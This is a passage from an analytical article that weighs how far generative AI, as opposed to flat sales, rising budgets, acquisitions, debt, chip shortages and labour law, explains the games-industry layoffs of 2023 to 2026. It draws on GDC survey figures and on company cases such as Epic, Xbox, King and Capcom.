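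$$(0.54 \times 39\%) + (0.46 \times 26\%) \approx 33\%$$

The extra Americans therefore explain only about one point of the rise from 28% to 34%.

### Flat sales, dearer games and acquisitions

The games industry boomed during the lockdowns and then almost stopped growing. The research company Newzoo estimated worldwide revenue at $184.4 billion in 2022, 4.3% less than in 2021, and at $187.7 billion in 2024. Adjusted for US inflation, revenue was about 16% lower in 2024 than in 2021. New games also had to compete with old ones. Newzoo found that about 60% of playing time on PCs and consoles in 2023 went to games at least six years old.

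Meanwhile, big games became much more expensive to make. Publishers told the UK's competition authority, during its review of Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, that major games planned for 2024 and 2025 had budgets of $200 million or more. Five years earlier, the usual range had been $50 million to $150 million.

Larger budgets make employment less secure even if total spending stays the same. A publisher with $400 million can fund four games at $100 million each or two at $200 million. If one game fails, the publisher might dismiss a quarter of its developers if it funded four games, or half if it funded two. Higher interest rates made it harder to find another investor after a failure, and Section 174 left US studios with less cash to survive one.

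Acquisitions also contributed to the layoffs. The Swedish group Embracer bought dozens of studios during the boom, then lost an expected $2 billion partnership in May 2023. It started a restructuring the next month and had cut almost 1,400 jobs by the end of the year. Microsoft laid off 1,900 people in its games business in January 2024, three months after it completed the Activision deal. Embracer's cuts are particularly hard to blame on AI, because they followed directly from the lost partnership and came when image generators could contribute little to a game beyond early concept art.

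In later deals, the effects of AI and debt are harder to separate. Investors led by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund agreed in September 2025 to buy Electronic Arts (EA) for $55 billion, $20 billion of which would be borrowed. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, that debt would cost $1.4 billion a year, more than EA's net profit of about $1.1 billion in its 2025 financial year. The Financial Times reported that the investors were counting on AI to reduce costs. If EA replaces artists with image generators to pay its lenders, both the buyout and AI could be causes of the job losses.

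### The reasons employers gave

For the January 2026 edition, GDC asked people affected by layoffs for up to three reasons that their current or former employer had given.

| Stated reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Completed project | 8% |
| Merger or acquisition | 6% |
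| Automation or AI | 6% |
| Tariffs or higher operating costs | 6% |
| Other | 7% |
| No reason given | 4% |

In the previous edition of the GDC survey, 22% of respondents cited restructuring, 18% falling revenue and 15% changes in the market, while 19% received no explanation, according to GamesBeat's *GDC Survey Reveals a Rocky Year of Layoffs and AI Skepticism*. The newer percentages are probably higher because GDC limited the question to people affected by layoffs, so they don't show that restructuring became more common.

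According to GDC's sign-up page for the November edition, *State of the Game Industry* (2026), the layoffs material covers who lost work and how confident people are about the future. The page doesn't mention employers' reasons, so the January figures are the better guide to stated causes.

The 6% who were told about AI are a share of survey respondents, not of jobs, so multiplying 6% by the tracker's 10,977 layoffs does not show how many games jobs AI eliminated in 2026. Suppose 100 respondents come from 100 different companies and six of them were told that AI was a reason. If those six companies each dismissed ten people, 60 jobs are involved. If one of them dismissed 3,000 instead, the total is over 3,000, but the survey result is still 6%.

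Respondents could also choose several reasons, so the answers add up to 219%. A company that blamed AI, a cancelled project and its budget counts under all three. Dividing each layoff equally among the reasons would lower AI's share to about 2.7%, or 300 jobs, but there is no basis for assuming that the reasons mattered equally. The periods don't match either, because the survey covers roughly 2025. Applying the 6% to that year's 9,197 layoffs would give about 550.

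None of these calculations estimates how many jobs would have been lost without AI, since the stated reasons for layoffs can overstate or understate its role. They also leave out jobs that studios never advertised and work they stopped sending to outside artists. The number of losses attributable to AI could therefore be far below or far above 660.

The 6% for mergers shows how little a stated reason can reveal. More than 450 respondents, about a fifth of the sample, said their company had gone through an acquisition, merger or closure in the past year. About 31% of them had been laid off, though GDC couldn't tell how many of those layoffs resulted from the change. An employer that removes duplicate teams after a merger can truthfully call it restructuring, and so can one that reorganises its art department around AI.

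Respondents gave their own explanations in more than 1,200 written answers. Besides budgets and market conditions, they often blamed mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations, tariffs and AI. One director in Washington state said they had already lost a job to AI and had "known countless others who have lost their jobs to AI". Such accounts make it very likely that AI has replaced some workers in games, but they don't show how common replacement is.

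### Epic's denial and Xbox's cuts

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, cut over 1,000 jobs in March 2026. In a memo to staff, its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, blamed a fall in *Fortnite* play that began in 2025 and said the layoffs were not related to AI.

Epic had reason to avoid blaming AI, since many players and developers dislike it, but the denial is fairly believable. In September 2023, when AI tools were much less capable, the company dismissed about 830 people for much the same reason, that it was spending more than it earned. A sharp fall in play would reduce Epic's income whether or not its artists used image generators. But Sweeney could speak only for Epic's own decisions. If AI raised console prices and so reduced the number of players, it could reduce Epic's revenue without replacing any of its staff.

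Xbox, Microsoft's games business, announced a plan in July 2026 to cut about 3,200 jobs. If ASGC counted the whole plan at once, the plan accounts for 29% of the layoffs recorded in 2026 by early November. Without it, the total would have been about 7,800, below the total for all of 2025. Xbox's reasons for the cuts may therefore explain much of the increase in 2026.

Financial distress is a weaker explanation at Xbox than at Epic, because Microsoft is very profitable. Microsoft laid off over 9,000 people in 2025, many of them in games, during a year of record performance, according to PC Gamer. But a profitable company can still cut a weak division, and Xbox's hardware revenue fell in every quarter of the year to June 2025. Bloomberg also reported in 2025 that Microsoft had set Xbox a profit-margin target of 30%, well above the industry norm.

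Microsoft was also spending enormous sums on AI, so some developers suspect that games staff are paying for data centres. If each of the 3,200 employees costs $200,000 a year, cutting their jobs saves $640 million. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, so the saving would cover

$$\frac{0.64}{80} = 0.8\%$$

Microsoft could therefore afford its data centres without laying off game developers. AI spending could still have contributed to the layoffs if managers demanded savings from every division to reassure shareholders, but only internal budgets could show whether Xbox would have kept more people without that spending.

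### King, Krafton and outsourced work

The clearest reports of AI directly replacing workers concern King, the Microsoft-owned maker of *Candy Crush*. In July 2025 the trade site MobileGamer.biz reported that King was cutting about 200 jobs. Unnamed employees said that AI tools were replacing level designers and copywriters who had helped build them.

These King employees knew which AI tools the company had and what the tools could do, unlike an illustrator whose client stops sending work. AI could also plausibly design levels for a puzzle game, because King needs thousands of them and software can test whether a player could complete each one. But the reports don't show how many of the 200 employees worked on levels or text, and the cuts were part of a larger round of layoffs at Microsoft.

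King's layoffs were part of a larger round at Microsoft, so the number of job losses attributable to AI depends on how Microsoft decided how many jobs King should cut. If Microsoft would have demanded 200 cuts regardless of AI, and AI only made level designers the easiest people to lose, then without AI King would have dismissed 200 people from other teams. In that case, AI caused the level designers to lose their jobs but did not increase the total. If Microsoft demanded 200 cuts instead of 100 because it knew about the AI tools, the additional 100 are attributable to AI.

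Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, declared an "AI-first" policy in October 2025 and committed about 100 billion won, roughly $70 million, to computing hardware. Within weeks it had frozen hiring, except for AI staff and teams working on original games, and offered employees up to three years' pay to resign. Krafton's profits were strong, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain these measures. Growing caution across the industry could still have contributed, and Krafton, like any listed company, had reason to present a smaller workforce as a sign of progress.

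Layoff trackers do not normally include voluntary resignations or unfilled posts, so one of the strongest cases for an AI effect may have added nothing to the count of 10,977.

The tallies also miss most outsourced work. Studios commonly pay other companies to produce extra artwork, test games, and translate and adapt them for other countries. In April 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that illustrators in China were losing games work to image generators. A freelancer who had earned thousands of yuan for a promotional picture was now getting requests to fix AI pictures for about a tenth of the price. A recruiter estimated that openings for games illustrators had fallen by about 70% in a year, but also blamed the weak economy and stricter regulation. China approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, which would have reduced the demand for artists even without AI.

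In July 2024, Wired reported a similar change at Activision, which had approved image generators for concept work and later laid off many of its 2D artists. The case is good evidence that AI changed how Activision made pictures, but weaker evidence that it determined how many artists lost their jobs, because the company was also going through its merger with Microsoft at the time.

The automation of testing is at an earlier stage. Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, announced in November 2025 that it aimed to automate 70% of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027. This target doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost. Studios also cut testers for other reasons. In early 2023, EA dismissed about 200 testers in Louisiana and moved testing for one of its games elsewhere.

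Translators who localise games are likely to be paid less because agencies have shifted to post-editing machine translations, and they can use the same method for game dialogue as for other text. Dialogue in a spreadsheet is harder to translate than a product manual, since a line may depend on who is speaking and what the player has done, but agencies may still offer the lower rate.

Keywords Studios, one of the largest outsourcing companies in games, tried to build a simple 2D game almost entirely with generative AI. It reported in 2024 that the tools could speed up some tasks but couldn't replace its staff. Keywords had a financial interest in this conclusion because it sells its staff's labour. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

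### Investment and memory chips

AI can also lead to layoffs by attracting money that would otherwise have gone into games. Some investors have moved from games to AI. Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups, estimated that AI companies received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from about a third in 2024.

A shift of investment from games to AI would fit the timing of only some of the job losses. Investment in games had already dropped sharply by 2023, when AI's share of venture capital was smaller and higher interest rates were reducing venture capital generally. Flat sales and rising budgets had also made games a worse investment, so much of the money might have left even without AI. It is more plausible that AI drew funding away from games in 2025 and 2026, when interest rates were below their peak but many studios still struggled to find funding.

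Expectations about AI may also contribute to layoffs. Shares in Unity, Roblox and Take-Two fell sharply after Google released its world generator, Project Genie, in January 2026, even though the tool couldn't make a commercial game. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares and may lead managers to cut costs.

More recently, AI has affected the games industry through a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres use large quantities of memory, and manufacturers have shifted production towards them because their operators pay more. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply larger customers. Consoles also need memory, so the shortage has raised the cost of making them and contributed to higher retail prices.

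Higher console prices should reduce game sales slowly, because people who already own a console can keep buying games. Suppose 100 million people own a console, and another 15 million would normally buy one this year. If higher prices reduce console sales by 10%, studios lose 1.5 million potential customers out of 115 million, or 1.3%. The loss grows if prices stay high for several years, and publishers who expect this may cancel projects early.

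Memory prices didn't rise steeply until late 2025, so they can't explain the layoffs of 2023 and 2024. The console price rises earlier in 2025 had other causes too, including US tariffs. AI's demand for memory may have contributed to the layoffs of 2026, but no published estimate isolates its effect.

### Which roles lost most

If studios were replacing people with AI, the losses should be concentrated in jobs AI could do. GamesHub's *GDC reports 41% of all game developers were impacted by layoffs* gives the breakdown by role from the 2025 survey, which covered roughly 2024.

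| Role | Layoff figure |
|---|---|
| Narrative | 19% |
| Production and team management | 16% |
| Visual arts | 16% |
| Programming and engineering | 12% |
| Game design | 9% |
| Business and finance | 6% |

The high figure for narrative fits an AI explanation, because chatbots could already write passable dialogue. The figure for artists fits less well, because it was no higher than the figure for producers, who plan schedules and manage teams, which AI could not easily do in 2024. Cancelled projects would better explain the losses among producers, since a cancelled project no longer needs anyone to manage it. They could also explain the losses among writers if studios cancelled games while much of the story was still unwritten.

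By the January 2026 edition, GDC had combined narrative with design. That group had the highest layoff rate in the previous 12 months, at 20%, and business operations had the lowest, at 8%. Yet 58% of business professionals used generative AI at work, a higher share than in almost any other group.

This doesn't rule out substitution, because AI may help an accountant while replacing a writer. But the tasks people reported give little sign of widespread substitution in art. Only 36% of respondents used generative AI at work, and 19% of those used it to generate assets, such as pictures and 3D models for a game:

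$$0.36 \times 0.19 \approx 7\%$$

By the same calculation, about 17% of all respondents used AI to help with code, and 29% used it for research or brainstorming. Some people may hide their use. One designer told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." A few users could also replace many artists, for example if one art director generates pictures for a whole studio.

By November 2026, the share of game developers using generative AI had risen to 40% (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). *Over A Third Of Game Developers Have Lost A Job* (Haddick, 2026) reports that 70% of developers who make only mobile games used it, compared with 58% of those who make free-to-play games and under a third of those who make premium games, which players pay for up front. If AI were the main cause of layoffs, mobile studios should have been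 hit hardest. King would fit that pattern, but many of the largest cuts came from companies that make expensive console games.

In *遊戲開發者大會報告*, 林 (2026) reports that 68% of respondents at the largest studios said their company had made layoffs in the past year, compared with 35% at older independent studios and 14% at newer ones. That difference exaggerates how risky large studios are, because a company with 2,000 employees is much more likely than one with five to lay off at least one person. In January's survey, 19% of people at the largest studios had lost a job in the past year, not far above the 15% at independent ones.

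### Whether cuts reversed earlier hiring

A post-pandemic correction should be largest where companies hired most, and it should end near the old trend. Company reports give roughly these headcounts:

| Company | 2020 | 2022 | Latest shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 4,000 | 7,700 | 5,000 (end of 2024) |
| Ubisoft | 18,000 | over 20,000 | 17,000 (September 2025) |
| EA | 9,800 | 12,900 | 14,500 (March 2025) |

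Unity, which makes software for building games, best fits the explanation that companies cut jobs because they had expanded too much. It added about 3,700 people in two years, partly by buying other companies, and then shed about 2,700. AI isn't needed to explain a reversal of that size, although it might have affected which jobs Unity cut.

Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*, ended up with fewer employees than it had before the boom. Disappointing sales are an obvious explanation for cuts that went beyond reversing the boom's hiring. EA's workforce grew even though the company announced layoffs in 2023 and 2024. Layoff trackers would count the people it dismissed but not those it hired, so adding up layoffs doesn't show how far employment in games has fallen.

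Some cuts come from the normal production cycle. 3DM notes that PlayStation recently laid off developers who had worked on *Ghost of Yōtei*, a commercial success. A studio needs fewer people after it finishes a large game, and it may lay some off if the next project isn't ready. Studios did this long before generative AI, although AI could make them less likely to rehire as many artists for the next game.

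The lack of rehiring is the best reason to doubt that the industry is still only correcting its pandemic hiring. In the November 2026 survey, 54% of respondents who had lost a job in the previous two years had not found another, and 林 reports that unemployment among respondents had risen to 21%, from 13% in the previous edition. A temporary correction should have eased by then. However, weak sales and scarce funding would also prevent recovery, so we can't conclude from the continued losses that AI is the cause.

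### Why Japanese studios made fewer layoffs

Japanese studios can use the same AI tools as American ones, yet Japan has had far fewer announced games layoffs. The GDC surveys can't measure the difference, because only about 1% of respondents in January, roughly 23 people, lived in Japan.

Low adoption of generative AI doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a 2025 survey by CESA, the Japanese games industry association, 51% of companies said they used it in development. In GDC's survey, 52% of respondents said their company or department used it. Japan doesn't appear to be far behind, although the first figure is a share of companies and the second is a share of workers.

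Employment law is a better explanation. Japanese courts can overturn a dismissal that lacks reasonable grounds. When an employer cuts jobs for economic reasons, the courts consider whether the cuts were necessary, whether the employer tried to avoid them, how it chose the workers and whether it consulted them properly. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal.

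The law also affects how companies reduce staff. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Bandai Namco, the publisher of *Elden Ring*, had moved about 200 employees into rooms with little or no work and that almost 100 had resigned. The company denied using the rooms to force people out. If the report is right, those who resigned lost their jobs but would not appear in a count of dismissals.

Comparing layoffs across a single company's offices in different countries is useful because the offices have the same owner and access to the same tools. Square Enix began laying off staff in Britain and the United States in November 2025, the same month it announced its plan to automate testing. It did not announce similar layoffs in Japan. Employment law may explain the difference, but weaker business overseas may also have contributed, since Square Enix was moving more of its work back to Japan.

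Strict employment law prevents layoffs in Japan whatever their cause, so the lack of them there is weak evidence about whether AI or financial pressure caused the American ones. Hiring is better evidence, because Japanese employers are free not to recruit. Capcom, the publisher of *Resident Evil*, has experimented with using generative AI to produce ideas for background objects. Its workforce nevertheless grew from about 3,200 in March 2021 to about 3,800 in March 2025, and it raised starting salaries by more than a quarter in 2025. Capcom would have little reason to compete so hard for graduates if it expected AI to replace its junior staff soon.

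Capcom was also selling a lot of games, and it might have hired even more people without AI. Japanese publishers generally benefited from interest rates that stayed below zero until March 2024 and a weak yen that increased the value of foreign sales, and most large publishers had avoided the costly acquisitions that damaged Embracer. Japan's experience therefore suggests that access to AI tools alone didn't cause mass job losses by 2025, but it can't show whether AI deepened cuts at companies already short of money.

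### The missing company data

To estimate AI's effect on games jobs, researchers would need each studio's headcount by role and month from about 2018, including unfilled posts and temporary contracts. They would also need to know when each team began using an AI tool, and for what purpose. The headcounts in public accounts combine concept artists with programmers and customer-support staff.

Headcounts also miss outsourced work, so researchers would need to know how much each studio spent on it. The number of finished pictures would help show whether the studio replaced the work or made a smaller game. Project budgets and cancellation dates would distinguish artists whom AI replaced from those whose games were cancelled.

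GDC could start with the answers it already has. Haddick reports that 23% of companies in the November survey prohibited AI and another 11% discouraged it. Researchers could compare cuts to artists with cuts to sound designers, both at studios that allow AI and at studios that ban it. A larger gap between the two groups at studios that allow AI would point to image generators. The comparison would have to account for studio size and type of game, because mobile companies use AI more and may have different finances from companies that make premium games. Researchers would also need to know each studio's policy before the layoffs, since a studio may adopt AI only after losing the people who used to do the work.
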